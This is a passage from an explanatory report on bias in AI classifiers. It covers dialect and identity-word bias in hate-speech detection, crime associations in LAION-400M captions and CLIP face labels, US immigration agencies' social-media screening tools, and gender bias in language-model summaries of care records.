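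This repair takes little effort, but someone first has to list the words that need it, and the researchers' list had only 51. They also point out that a biased score can have different effects depending on how people use it. If a website deletes high-scoring comments, its users will find it harder to discuss gay life. If moderators review high-scoring comments first and then publish the harmless ones, comments that mention being gay may appear sooner than others. The housing office's classifier would likewise harm a gay tenant if it sent flagged messages to the slow queue, but the tenant would get a faster reply if clerks read flagged messages first.

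### African American English

African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. Many Black Americans use it, though not in every setting, and so do some people who are not Black. Bias against the dialect is a harder problem than bias against identity words because a classifier can associate many small features of the dialect with toxicity.

Two studies measured the effect using software that estimates a tweet's dialect from its words, based on millions of tweets with known locations and census data about who lives there. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on the Davidson dataset and on Founta and colleagues' dataset of about 100,000 tweets, then counted errors on tweets held back from the same datasets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive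 Language Detection Datasets*, trained simpler classifiers on five Twitter datasets and ran them on a large general collection of tweets. Both studies used "white-aligned" English, meaning language typical of tweets from mostly white areas, as the comparison group.

| Study | Training data | What the researchers counted | African American English (%) | White-aligned English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
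| Sap and colleagues | Davidson | Non-offensive tweets called offensive | 46.3 | 9.0 |
| Sap and colleagues | Founta | Non-abusive tweets called abusive | 26.0 | 4.5 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Davidson | All tweets called offensive | 17.3 | 6.5 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Davidson | All tweets called hate speech | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Founta | All tweets called abusive | 17.8 | 8.0 |

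The 46.3% figure comes from a dataset in which every tweet contains a word from the Hatebase list, so it doesn't mean that the classifier would flag nearly half of a Black user's harmless messages. The 17.3% figure is a better guide to ordinary tweets, though nobody checked how many of those really were offensive. Both studies assume that speakers of one dialect are not inherently more abusive than speakers of another, and if that is right, most of the gap is error.

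Sap and colleagues' classifier correctly labelled 94.3% of the tweets in African American English but only 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. This is probably because workers had labelled so many of the African American English tweets "offensive" that a classifier could score well by nearly always predicting that label. A buyer who compared only accuracy figures would conclude that the classifier worked best for the people it wrongly flagged most often.

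Keyword sampling probably explains part of the gap. Some Hatebase terms are common in African American English, so the Davidson dataset contains too many tweets in that dialect, most of them labelled offensive. One term, a spelling of the n-word that many Black users treat as a casual form of address, appeared fifteen times as often in the African American English tweets as in the white-aligned ones. When Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber looked only at tweets containing it, their classifier classified 57.8% of the African American English tweets as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the white-aligned ones, reversing the gap. In most of their other comparisons, the gap narrowed but did not disappear, which suggests that the classifiers had also learned to flag more innocuous features of the dialect.

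Davidson and Weber, who had helped create the 2017 dataset, joined Bhattacharya in warning against using any of the five datasets to take action against people's posts. Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues at Twitter wrote in *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (2022) that the company's English-language abuse models risked making marginalised groups less visible on the platform.

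### What labellers bring to the task

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists three possible sources of bias against identity words: the people who post, the people who label, and the way researchers choose posts for labelling. Better sampling would not fix bias from the labellers, so Sap and colleagues tested the labellers separately.

Crowd workers judged 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five judgements per tweet in each. One group saw only the tweet, another was also told its likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the text judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of cases. This fell to 33.1% with the information about dialect and 30.1% with the prompt about race. Only the prompt about race made a significant difference to how often workers said these tweets offended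 them personally, lowering the share from 26.9% to 18.0%.

A sentence of instructions can change a large share of the labels at almost no cost, but the changed labels may not all have been better. Three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

In a three-part study, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) tried to trace a classifier's errors back to its labellers' stereotypes. They used a theory from social psychology that people judge groups mainly on warmth (whether they seem friendly) and competence (whether they seem capable).

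In the first study, 857 American adults rated eight groups, including Muslims, women and immigrants, on traits such as friendliness and intelligence. They then judged 56 Gab posts about those groups. For each extra point they gave a group for competence on an eight-point scale, participants applied about 3% more hate labels to posts about it and disagreed less with other participants about those posts. Ratings of warmth made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people are less alert to attacks on groups they consider incompetent.

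The second part used 27,665 Gab posts that 18 trained research assistants had labelled. Davani and colleagues had no stereotype ratings from these assistants, so they measured stereotypes in language instead, using word vectors. These are lists of numbers that represent how words are used, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The researchers calculated how close each group's vector was to the vectors for nearly 200 words about competence and a similar number about warmth. The assistants disagreed more about posts that mentioned groups that scored low on either measure.

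For the third part, the researchers fine-tuned Google's language model BERT on 80% of the Gab posts and tested it on the rest, repeating this 100 times with different random splits. The classifier wrongly flagged more harmless posts and missed more hateful ones when the posts were about groups that the word vectors placed low on warmth or competence.

The link from labellers to errors is weaker than the paper's title implies. The vectors in the last two parts came from Wikipedia rather than from the labellers, and BERT was also trained on Wikipedia, so the classifier could have picked up the same associations during pretraining. An "error" here means a departure from the assistants' majority vote. That vote was less reliable where the assistants disagreed, so even an unbiased classifier would appear to make more mistakes there. The first part is the most direct evidence about people, but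 it involved no classifier, and earlier labellers had struggled to agree on its 56 posts.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises more direct evidence from a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues. Labellers with more racist beliefs were more likely to see toxicity in African American English and less likely to see it in anti-Black language.

### Tests of newer models

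Most of these studies used small classifiers that few developers would build from scratch today, but some models of that generation are still widely used. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested one of them, toxic-bert, and found that it scored text in African American English as 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as text in standard American English. For "identity hate", the ratio was 8.8. Ratios of average scores can be large even when both scores are tiny, so they don't show how many more people a given threshold would affect. Ghimire also argues, using an interactive tool that lets users move the threshold, that the harm comes largely from this setting, which looks neutral but which a person chose.

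The problem persists in newer language models, as the Gemma results on posts about LGBTQ+ people showed. Dialect also affects how current models describe people. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that at least nine of ten models associated speakers of African American English with negative adjectives.

Sabadin and colleagues ran the broadest recent test of moderation systems. The three authors, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, tested five open systems in 11 languages. The systems ranged from a keyword list to two current "guard models", which are language models built to screen text for harm. The test cases came in contrasting pairs, such as an English pair that uses "queer" in a sneer at one person and in a sentence about fighting for queer rights. A system passed in a language if it ranked hateful cases above harmless ones about as reliably as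 a single native speaker could tell them apart.

The systems fell short in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. Sabadin and colleagues also found that a language can look fairly treated because a system performs badly in it. A system that detects almost no abuse in a language will flag hardly any harmless messages but will also miss most of the threats, so a buyer needs to see both error rates.

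The same paper describes a 2021 result that helps explain why some of these errors persist. Four systems, two of them commercial, judged almost all harmless swearing correctly but only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs. Sabadin and colleagues think the reason is that training data contains plenty of friendly swearing but very few friendly slurs. If they are right, larger models will not necessarily fix the problem, but training on more examples from the communities that use these words might.

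In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) examined models' confidence as well as their answers. They compared 11 models with labels from white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a model's probabilities and a person's label. If two models agree with a labeller that a post is hateful, one with a probability of 0.90 and the other with 0.55, their Brier scores are 0.01 and about 0.20. A small change in the post's wording could reverse the second model's answer.

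Eight of the models were fine-tuned classifiers, and the other three, Mistral, Olmo and Bloom, were prompted language models. Some models matched the labels given by minority groups accurately but with low confidence, which an accuracy score would not show. Urbinati and colleagues describe this as hidden discrimination against non-white people. That seems too strong, because they measured how well a model's labels match each group's, and a model can match a group's labels while still handling that group's own messages badly. Their method could still help a public body find the messages that a clerk should read.

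### Is there one correct label?

All these error rates depend on knowing the correct label for each post. Sap and colleagues point out that speakers of African American English understand many of the flagged phrases as harmless, so a worker who marks one as offensive has misread it. Sabadin and colleagues judge machines by the standard of native speakers for much the same reason. On this view, a post has a correct label if the definition is clear and the labeller knows the language and context.

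Schöpke-Gonzalez, Kim and Hemphill (2025), in *Embracing Training Dataset Bias for Automated Harmful Detection*, argue by contrast that developers and online communities should stop trying to minimise bias and instead choose it deliberately, to suit the people who use a particular site. They analysed how 2,180 American labellers judged 101 social-media comments. Religion and party affiliation affected the labels most, followed by political ideology, and then by identities such as age, gender and race. Recruiting labellers of more races and genders may therefore not fix a dataset, because the group might still lean heavily towards one party or religion.

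Disagreement among labellers also supports doubts that each post has a single correct label. The assistants who labelled the Gab posts had an agreement score of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although a version adjusted for the rarity of hate speech gave 0.67. Davani and colleagues wrote in the first part of their work that they assumed no "ground truth", but in the third they counted every departure from the majority vote as an error. Bias is difficult to measure without treating some label as correct.

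A dispute over the Davidson dataset seems to be partly about missing information. Critics objected that its workers should never have labelled the casual spelling of the n-word offensive, because it is so common in African American English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber agreed that Black users should not be penalised for it, but asked what a moderator should do when a white user directs it at a Black user. Most people would probably agree on the answer if they knew who was speaking to whom, but the text may be identical in both cases, and a dataset of text alone lacks that information. Platforms hold much of this context, which is one reason to involve them in curating labels. Other disagreements, such as whether a harsh attack on a religion is hate speech, would remain even with full context.

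A public body that believes messages have correct labels should test a classifier before buying it, as it would a measuring instrument. The housing office would have people who know its tenants' dialects label a few thousand old messages. It would then ask each vendor for false positives and missed threats by group, and reject any product with too large a gap between groups. If the office sides with Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues, it should first ask whose judgement the labels represent. *Using Off-the-Shelf Harmful Content Detection Models* (2025), which Schöpke-Gonzalez also co-wrote, notes that people who need a classifier typically either collect their own labels or use a ready-made model. An office that uses a ready-made model adopts the judgement of labellers it knows nothing about.

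Choosing a bias is harder to defend in a public office than on a forum, though. People who dislike a forum's rules can go elsewhere, but tenants have only one housing office, and it owes all of them the same treatment. However, the office can ask labellers a narrower question than a platform can. "Does this message threaten a member of staff?" should divide them much less than "Is this offensive?" If the office collected several labels for each message and kept them all, not just the majority vote, it could see where tenants and staff disagreed and leave similar messages in the ordinary queue for a clerk to read.

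## LAION-400M: how web captions link ethnic groups with crime in image models

A classifier can learn a false association from pictures as well as from comments. If captions mention crime more often for photographs of Black men, a model trained on them may associate Black men with crime, even if every caption is accurate. Researchers can look for such patterns in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. The German non-profit LAION released it in 2021 for training models like CLIP, which OpenAI had introduced earlier that year to match images with text.

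### From web page to training pair

OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million pairs of images and texts. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI searched for pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. It never released the pairs, so most later versions of CLIP learned from LAION's collections instead.

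Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset*, describes how LAION built its collection from Common Crawl. Volunteers' computers searched pages crawled between 2014 and 2021 for images with alt text, descriptions that website owners can add to images for people who use screen readers. The software dropped texts shorter than five characters, files smaller than 5 KB, and duplicates. It then used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each image matched its text, and dropped pairs that scored below 0.3. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, say they chose this threshold by inspecting examples. This left 413 million captions with links to their images.

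The matching seems to have worked well, since LAION checked 3,456 pairs by hand and found only three bad captions. But a caption can match an image and still do harm. If a website captions a photograph of a young Black man "thug", CLIP might well score the pair highly. The pair could then help train the next model, because developers train new CLIP models on data filtered by an older one, as *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) explains.

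Small changes to the threshold can greatly change the size of a dataset. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp examined LAION-5B, a later collection of 5.85 billion pairs. They calculated that raising its threshold by 0.01 would have removed 937 million pairs, or 16% of the total.

### How much comes from social platforms

The share of LAION-400M that comes from social platforms is unknown, although someone could count it from the image addresses listed in the dataset. The available figures are for LAION-5B. Buschek and Thorp found that Pinterest supplied about 2.5% of its image-caption pairs and Shopify, which hosts online shops, supplied 2.4%. These shares change when developers select from the collection. Willison's *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* covers 12 million LAION images with high scores for visual appeal, 8.5% of which came from Pinterest.

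These figures partly reflect who writes alt text. Buschek and Thorp point out that Pinterest builds its captions from alt text, and that shop owners write it to rank higher in search results. Twitter users have rarely written any, so few of their images would have qualified. LAION's *Questions, answered* adds that Common Crawl obeyed websites' instructions to crawlers, so a platform could keep its pages out. The findings below are therefore evidence about web data in general and may not hold for a dataset made up only of social-media posts.

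### How CLIP chooses a label

CLIP has one part that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for text. Training adjusts both parts so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. CLIP measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a list of candidate labels, such as "a photo of a damp wall" and "a photo of a broken boiler". CLIP compares the image with each label and needs no further training. A standard formula then turns the similarities into scores that add up to 1:

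$$s_j = \frac{e^{100\,c_j}}{\sum_k e^{100\,c_k}}$$

Here $c_j$ is the cosine similarity between the image and label *j*. Multiplying by 100 turns small differences in similarity into large differences in score. With only two labels, if the image has a similarity of 0.25 with the first and 0.22 with the second, the first gets a score of 95%.

Because the scores always add up to 1, one label usually gets the highest score even if none fits. With only the two labels above, CLIP would have to classify a photograph of a bicycle as either a damp wall or a broken boiler.

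### Labelling 200 million pictures of people

To measure how LAION-400M portrays different groups, researchers need to know who is in the images, but the captions rarely include this information. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) automated the labelling in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. Their copy of the dataset had about 376 million image-caption pairs because some images were no longer online. They used an object detector to draw a box around each person, then discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high because gender is hard to recognise at that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

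The researchers then built two classifiers, one for perceived gender and one for perceived race or ethnicity. They had three existing vision-language models label samples of 3 million boxes for gender and 7 million for race, and trained their classifiers mostly on boxes where all three models agreed. The labels describe how people look to others, which may differ from how they identify.

Two people checked 648 of the images. The gender classifier never confused men with women, although it sometimes assigned a gender where the checkers thought it was unclear. On race, the average agreement score between the classifier and the checkers was 0.638 out of a possible 1, slightly below the 0.654 between the two checkers. The classifier was therefore about as consistent as a person, but people are not very consistent at this task. Disagreement was high over who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern,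 which matters for the most striking result below.

### Who appears with crime words

Girrbach and colleagues made a list of 63 crime-related words, including "thief", "terrorist", "suspect" and "corruption", and retrieved every image whose caption contained one. They then compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole dataset:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{share of images with crime words}}{\text{share of all images}} - 1$$

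Men appeared with crime words 57% more than expected. The results by perceived race or ethnicity were:

| Group | Difference from expected share |
|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These are relative figures. If people perceived as Middle Eastern made up 2% of all the images, they would make up about 6% of those with crime words in their captions. The figures do not mean that most captions of Middle Eastern people mention crime.

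A word count also doesn't show what role the person in the picture played. The list includes "assault", "prosecution" and "battery", so some of the images may show victims, lawyers or power tools. Many others are presumably news photographs with accurate captions, though a model could still learn a harmful association from them.

The race classifier could have inflated the Middle Eastern figure. Girrbach and colleagues noticed that their gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when a person was mostly hidden. If the race classifier similarly relied on soldiers or ruined buildings in the background, it would label too many people in war reports as Middle Eastern. The group is so small that, in the example above, wrongly adding four in every 100 crime-related images would triple its share from 2% to 6%. This problem would affect the figure for Black people less because they are the second-largest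 labelled group.

Girrbach and colleagues also measured the captions' emotional tone. Among non-neutral captions, 40% of those for people perceived as Middle Eastern were negative, the highest share of any ethnic group. The share was 33% for men and 21% for women. These findings support the crime-word results, but they depend on the same race and gender labels.

### Measuring whether bias passes to the model

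Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether models pick up the skew in the captions, mainly for gender. They used words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". Their main list had 2,261 words that each appeared at least 100 times in the captions.

The dataset measure for a word is the share of images that show women, counting only images that have the word in their captions and show either only men or only women. If 150 of 1,000 such images for "sailor" showed women, the measure would be 0.15.

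For the model measure, they calculated how much closer CLIP places the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men:

$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_F - \bar{s}_M}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{s}_F$ is the word's average cosine similarity with *F*, a set of pictures of women, and $\bar{s}_M$ is its average with *M*, a set of pictures of men. The denominator, $\sigma$, is the standard deviation of the similarities across all the pictures. Suppose "sailor" averages 0.20 with the women and 0.22 with the men, and the standard deviation is 0.02. Then *d* is −1, so CLIP associates the word more with men than with women.

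The researchers then fitted a straight line to predict the model measure from the dataset measure. The line explained 57% to 71% of the variance, depending on which pictures they used for *F* and *M*, and fitted best with pictures from LAION-400M itself. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models, and Girrbach and colleagues got similar results (63% and 64%) for two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose developers had trained it on parts of LAION-5B.

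Girrbach and colleagues summarise this as predicting 60–70% of the models' gender bias. The percentage concerns differences between words, such as why "sailor" leans more towards men than "client" does, not the total amount of bias. If training moved every word equally far towards men, the model would become more biased but the percentage would stay the same. Something like this may have happened in CLIP, where words that appeared about equally often with men and women still tended to lean towards men. A developer who balanced the captions for every word might therefore still end up with a biased model.

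The result is also a correlation. Feng and colleagues had retrained RoBERTa on partisan text, but Girrbach and colleagues did not retrain CLIP on altered data. The captions very plausibly influenced the model, since it learned from them, but other features of the data could account for part of the pattern. For example, a word can pick up a gender association from words that often appear near it. A stricter test would be to train CLIP once on the original pairs and once on a rebalanced set, and compare the two models.

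The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who were not White. The evidence on crime words is also thin. Almost all of the 59 crime words common enough to test were associated more with men than with women in both the captions and CLIP, but the association in the captions was a poor guide to how strong it was in CLIP. The study therefore shows that the captions link Black and Middle Eastern people with crime, but not that CLIP learned the link from the captions.

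### Hateful captions

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, has led several audits of LAION's data and the models trained on it. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared the captions in LAION-400M with those in LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, by running a hate-speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from the first and 12.8 million from the second.

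The classifier flagged 0.298% of the captions in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger one. Birhane and colleagues report an increase of nearly 12%, a cautious figure that allows for sampling error. The difference is about five captions in 10,000, but because the larger dataset has far more captions, these rates imply about 8 million flagged captions, compared with 1.2 million in the smaller one. One possible reason for the higher rate is that LAION had lowered the matching threshold from 0.3 to 0.28.

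Some of the flagged captions are harmless. One, a joke urging a man to burn his trousers, scored 0.517 for aggression, just above the threshold of 0.5. When Girrbach and colleagues ran the same software on all of LAION-400M, many of the captions that scored high for hate were sexual content.

LAION tags sexual images so that developers can leave them out. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) found that traces of hateful text remained even after strict filtering, because the tags are based on the images alone.

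### Faces labelled "criminal"

Birhane's team also tested how CLIP models classify faces, using photographs of 597 people from the Chicago Face Database, who had stated their own race and gender. All wore the same grey T-shirt and had a neutral expression. Each model had to choose from eight labels: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". All but the first came from OpenAI's bias test.

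*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) compared models of the same design trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B-en. The table shows what percentage of men three of the designs labelled "criminal". The figures for Black men in the last row come from the 2023 audit, and those for Latino men are approximate.

| Model | Black men, 400M | Black men, 2B | Latino men, 400M | Latino men, 2B |
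|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 (smaller) | 99.5 | 79.6 | 98.1 | 51.0 |
| ViT-B-16 (smaller) | 89.0 | 49.5 | 84.1 | 38.5 |
| ViT-L-14 (larger) | 14.0 | 77.4 | 2 | 71 |

The larger dataset made the largest model much more likely to label Black and Latino men as criminals, but it made the smaller models less likely to do so. The largest model's result alone is therefore incomplete evidence that bigger datasets make bias worse. Birhane and colleagues report that every model gave the "criminal" label more often to Black and Latino people than to White and Asian people, whichever dataset it was trained on. With LAION-400M, for example, ViT-B-16 gave the label to 63% of White men and 42% of Asian men.

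The high percentages depend heavily on the choice of labels. "Human being" was the only label that fitted, and few people would caption a portrait that way. The largest model trained on LAION-400M gave one of the seven offensive labels to 81% of all faces, and the version trained on the larger dataset gave one to 91%. Much of the jump in "criminal" labels therefore probably came from faces that the LAION-400M model had given another offensive label, such as "suspicious person". Birhane and colleagues warn that replacing "human being" with a synonym, or rewording the labels, could reverse some of their results.

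Hateful captions alone are unlikely to explain the jump. An extra five captions in 10,000 seems far too few to raise the rate for Black men by 63 percentage points, and they can't explain why the smaller models improved. The models may also have differed in training settings such as batch size, which the researchers could not control.

### If a public body sorted images this way

Suppose the housing office used CLIP to sort the photographs that tenants attach to repair requests, with labels such as "damp wall" and "broken window". The associations between faces and crime would rarely matter there. But if the office also used CLIP to sort pictures from its entrance cameras, and sent a guard whenever CLIP chose the label "suspicious person", the guard would probably, on the evidence above, stop Black and Latino residents more often than others who behaved the same way.

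The office could lower the risk by using labels that describe a scene, such as "a man standing in a hallway", instead of labels that judge a person. It should also test the labels on photographs of people from different groups. These precautions would be harder to apply to a search tool. If a police officer typed "thief" into a program that ranks thousands of camera images by their similarity to the word, even a slight bias could affect whose faces appeared on the first page, which might be the only page the officer looked at.

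The people who built these datasets warn against such uses. Schuhmann wrote that LAION-400M was not meant for "any real-world production or application". *DataComp* (2023), which introduced a similar collection called CommonPool, says its makers do not condone using CommonPool, or models trained on it, for any decisions involving people. Companies have not always followed this kind of advice. Buschek and Thorp name Midjourney and Stable Diffusion as products built partly on LAION-5B, which LAION later withdrew because it contained illegal images.

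Girrbach's and Birhane's teams tested datasets and models but did not study how public bodies used them, so their work documents no case in which a CLIP model changed an official decision. To document one, a researcher would need to know which model a public body used and which labels it chose, and have records of what staff did with the images the model picked out.

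## When public bodies screen posts and assess people's cases

Public bodies rarely publish which models they use or what their staff do with the results, so it is hard to trace how a classifier's error affects an official decision. US immigration agencies are a partial exception, because federal rules require them to list their AI tools. Researchers have also tested language models on summarising the care records of older people in London and on judging defendants in imaginary trials.

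### Why most flags are wrong when threats are rare

Suppose an agency runs a classifier over a million posts, of which 1,000 contain real threats. The classifier detects 90% of the threats and has a false positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 900 posts, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is

$$\frac{900}{900 + 9{,}990} \approx 8.3\%$$

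About eleven of every twelve flagged posts are harmless. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for even half the flags to be right.

If the false positive rate were 2% for people who write in a particular dialect, a million of their posts with the same number of threats would produce 19,980 false flags, and precision would fall to 4.3%. The vendor could still truthfully advertise that the classifier clears 98% of these people's harmless posts. Hate-speech classifiers trained on labelled tweets often had wider gaps in false positive rates between dialects than this.

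Agencies often screen people rather than single posts, which makes a false flag more likely. If errors were independent, someone with 50 harmless posts would have about a 40% chance of at least one false flag from a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts, and a 64% chance if it wrongly flags 2%. But errors are not independent, because a classifier that misclassifies a phrase once will probably do so every time. False flags will therefore be concentrated among the people who use that phrase most.

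### The tools US immigration agencies use

Three agencies in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) look at social-media posts: Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which checks travellers; Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people; and Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications.

A CBP officer can use a system called Babel X to find a traveller's social media posts from just a name, email address or telephone number. Vice's *Homeland Security Uses AI Tool to Analyze Social Media of U.S. Citizens*, based on an internal CBP document, reports that the results can sometimes link those posts to a Social Security number and location data. CBP has used the system on US citizens as well as refugees and asylum seekers. Documented's *How AI Is Reshaping U.S. Immigration Enforcement* reports that the DHS inventory still includes Babel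 as a way to compile information on travellers who may face further screening.

Another CBP tool, Fivecast Onyx, can sort posts by sentiment and by emotions such as anger and disgust, according to a company document that 404 Media obtained. CBP said it does not use Onyx, or a monitoring tool called Dataminr, to vet people or process travel applications. 404 Media's *The AI Tools CBP Is Using to Scan Social Media* notes that CBP did not explain further. It is therefore unclear what officers do with a post marked "anger".

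CBP also uses NexisXplore, which translates text, recognises objects in images and suggests accounts that may belong to a person. DHS's inventory entry, *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, describes an analyst comparing these matches with government records to find more "derogatory information".

ICE has concentrated on what people write about it. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Set Up A Social Media Dragnet* (2025) reports that in early 2025 the agency sought a contractor to classify posts as positive, neutral or negative and count negative references to it each week. Later that year it signed a five-year, $5.7 million contract for a monitoring platform from Zignal Labs, according to procurement records cited in Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025). In December 2026 *The Christian Science Monitor* and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley described documents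 in which ICE planned to watch "all social media activities" in real time. The platforms included X, Reddit and Pinterest, according to *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026). *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that contractors may also build profiles that include people's locations and deleted messages. The monitoring already faces a free-speech lawsuit under the First Amendment.

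Counting negative posts can do harm even when every post is classified correctly. A perfect sentiment classifier would mark an angry post about a neighbour's deportation as negative, even though it isn't a threat. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) argues that people who think they are being watched may stop publishing critical opinions. The advocacy group wants Congress to bar federally funded law enforcement from running sentiment analysis on whole populations' posts. Its examples include a 2021 US Postal Service programme that used AI tools to follow right-leaning accounts on Parler and Telegram, so the targets have not all shared the same politics.

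Less is known about local police. In the best-known case, the American Civil Liberties Union found in 2016 that police had used a tool called Geofeedia to track people on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram who were protesting against police brutality (recounted in The Verge's *ICE Is Building a Social Media Panopticon*). That case concerned whom the police chose to watch, so it provides little evidence of how often a classifier was wrong.

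### What a flag can lead to

At the border, a match in NexisXplore can lead to further inspection, and officers can use what they find when deciding whether to admit someone. CBP reportedly keeps personal information from one social-media tracking tool for 75 years, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*.

The consequences have been most severe for foreign students. In 2025 the State Department announced that it would use AI to examine student-visa holders' posts. The government revoked hundreds of students' visas, many of them over protests against Israel, and detained some critics of Israel. The agencies behind the screening programme, "Catch and Revoke", did not answer Documented's questions about its contracts. Because outsiders do not know which tool the agencies used, they cannot tell whether a classifier flagged any particular student, let alone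 whether biased training data was the reason.

Errors can also cause smaller harms. USCIS uses a classifier to label the documents applicants upload and decide which ones an officer sees first. According to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's alert *Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Immigration Adjudications*, immigration lawyers report that USCIS has asked applicants for documents they had already sent, which would fit with the classifier mislabelling them. USCIS has published no error rate for the classifier.

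### Missing error rates and vague training data

As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published error rates for Babel X, Onyx, Zignal or NexisXplore, overall or by dialect. The problem goes back to at least 2017, when DHS's Inspector General reviewed three pilot programmes for screening visitors' posts and found that the department had set few criteria for how accurate the screening had to be, according to The Verge's *New watchdog report sheds light on Customs social-media screenings*.

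Newer federal rules do require agencies to test "high-impact" tools before using them, monitor them for harm, train staff and give people a way to appeal. A tool is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that DHS classed 55 of the 238 AI uses in its January 2026 inventory as high-impact, and that more than 80% of the risk management fields across the whole inventory appeared to be empty.

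CBP had been using NexisXplore, one of the high-impact tools, since the start of 2025, but the January entry still listed its testing, impact assessment and staff training as "in-progress". DHS posted a revised inventory in July, three months after the deadline for meeting the rules or dropping a tool. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the revision filled in most of the missing sections for high-impact tools, but also downgraded some tools, in one case without explanation, and deleted information about their safeguards. Even when an agency has finished a test, knowing that is of limited use if the agency doesn't publish the result.

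The NexisXplore entry gives unusual detail about training data. It states that the data came from several social-media and news sites and partly from the vendor, and covered many "language types and vernaculars" to avoid bias against any group. A public body has therefore confirmed that it uses a tool trained partly on social-media data. But collecting posts in many dialects does not ensure that people label them correctly, and the entry gives no error rates by group. The entry also lists no demographic variables, but this does little to prevent bias because a classifier can respond to someone's dialect without having data on their race.

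The training data behind ICE's tool for sorting tips from the public is harder to trace. Commercial language models write a short summary of each tip and recommend a category from a fixed list, and the analyst sees the summary before the details. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes the training data only as "public domain data", which presumably means text that anyone can read online rather than text free of copyright. DHS did no further training, so the tool is a prompted classifier, which may keep most of the underlying model's bias. DHS classes it as "not high-impact", so the testing rules for high-impact tools don't cover it.

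No one has publicly traced a biased decision by these agencies to platform data, and in most cases no outsider has been able to check. Some tools for assessing people may depend little on social-media posts. ICE's Hurricane Score, which it retired in 2026, rated from one to five how likely someone was to evade the authorities while their immigration case was pending. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher, told FedScoop that models of this sort use demographic and behavioural variables. Cleaning up data from platforms such as Reddit would not fix any bias in a score built on those variables.

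### Summaries of care records

Care services in the US and UK already use language models to write or shorten case notes. These summaries can affect how a person's case is classified, because a care manager who reads one may decide that the person's needs are more or less urgent. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), a London School of Economics study, used real records from a London council to test whether models summarise the same needs differently for women and men.

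Rickman took social workers' descriptions of older people's needs and used Llama 3 to make a second version of each with only the gender changed. "Mrs Smith is an 87 year old, white British woman" became "Mr Smith is an 87 year old, white British man". Rickman dropped records that would make no sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences no longer had the same number of words. That left 617 pairs. Rickman then summarised every version with Llama 3 and Gemma, both from 2024, and two older models, Meta's BART and Google's T5. Each model summarised each version at six length limits, which produced 29,616 summaries in total.

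Since the paired texts contained the same health words, an unbiased model should use them about equally often for women and men. Rickman counted these totals:

| Model | Physical health, women | Physical health, men | Mental health, women | Mental health, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 14,391 | 15,065 | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| Llama 3 | 13,696 | 13,618 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
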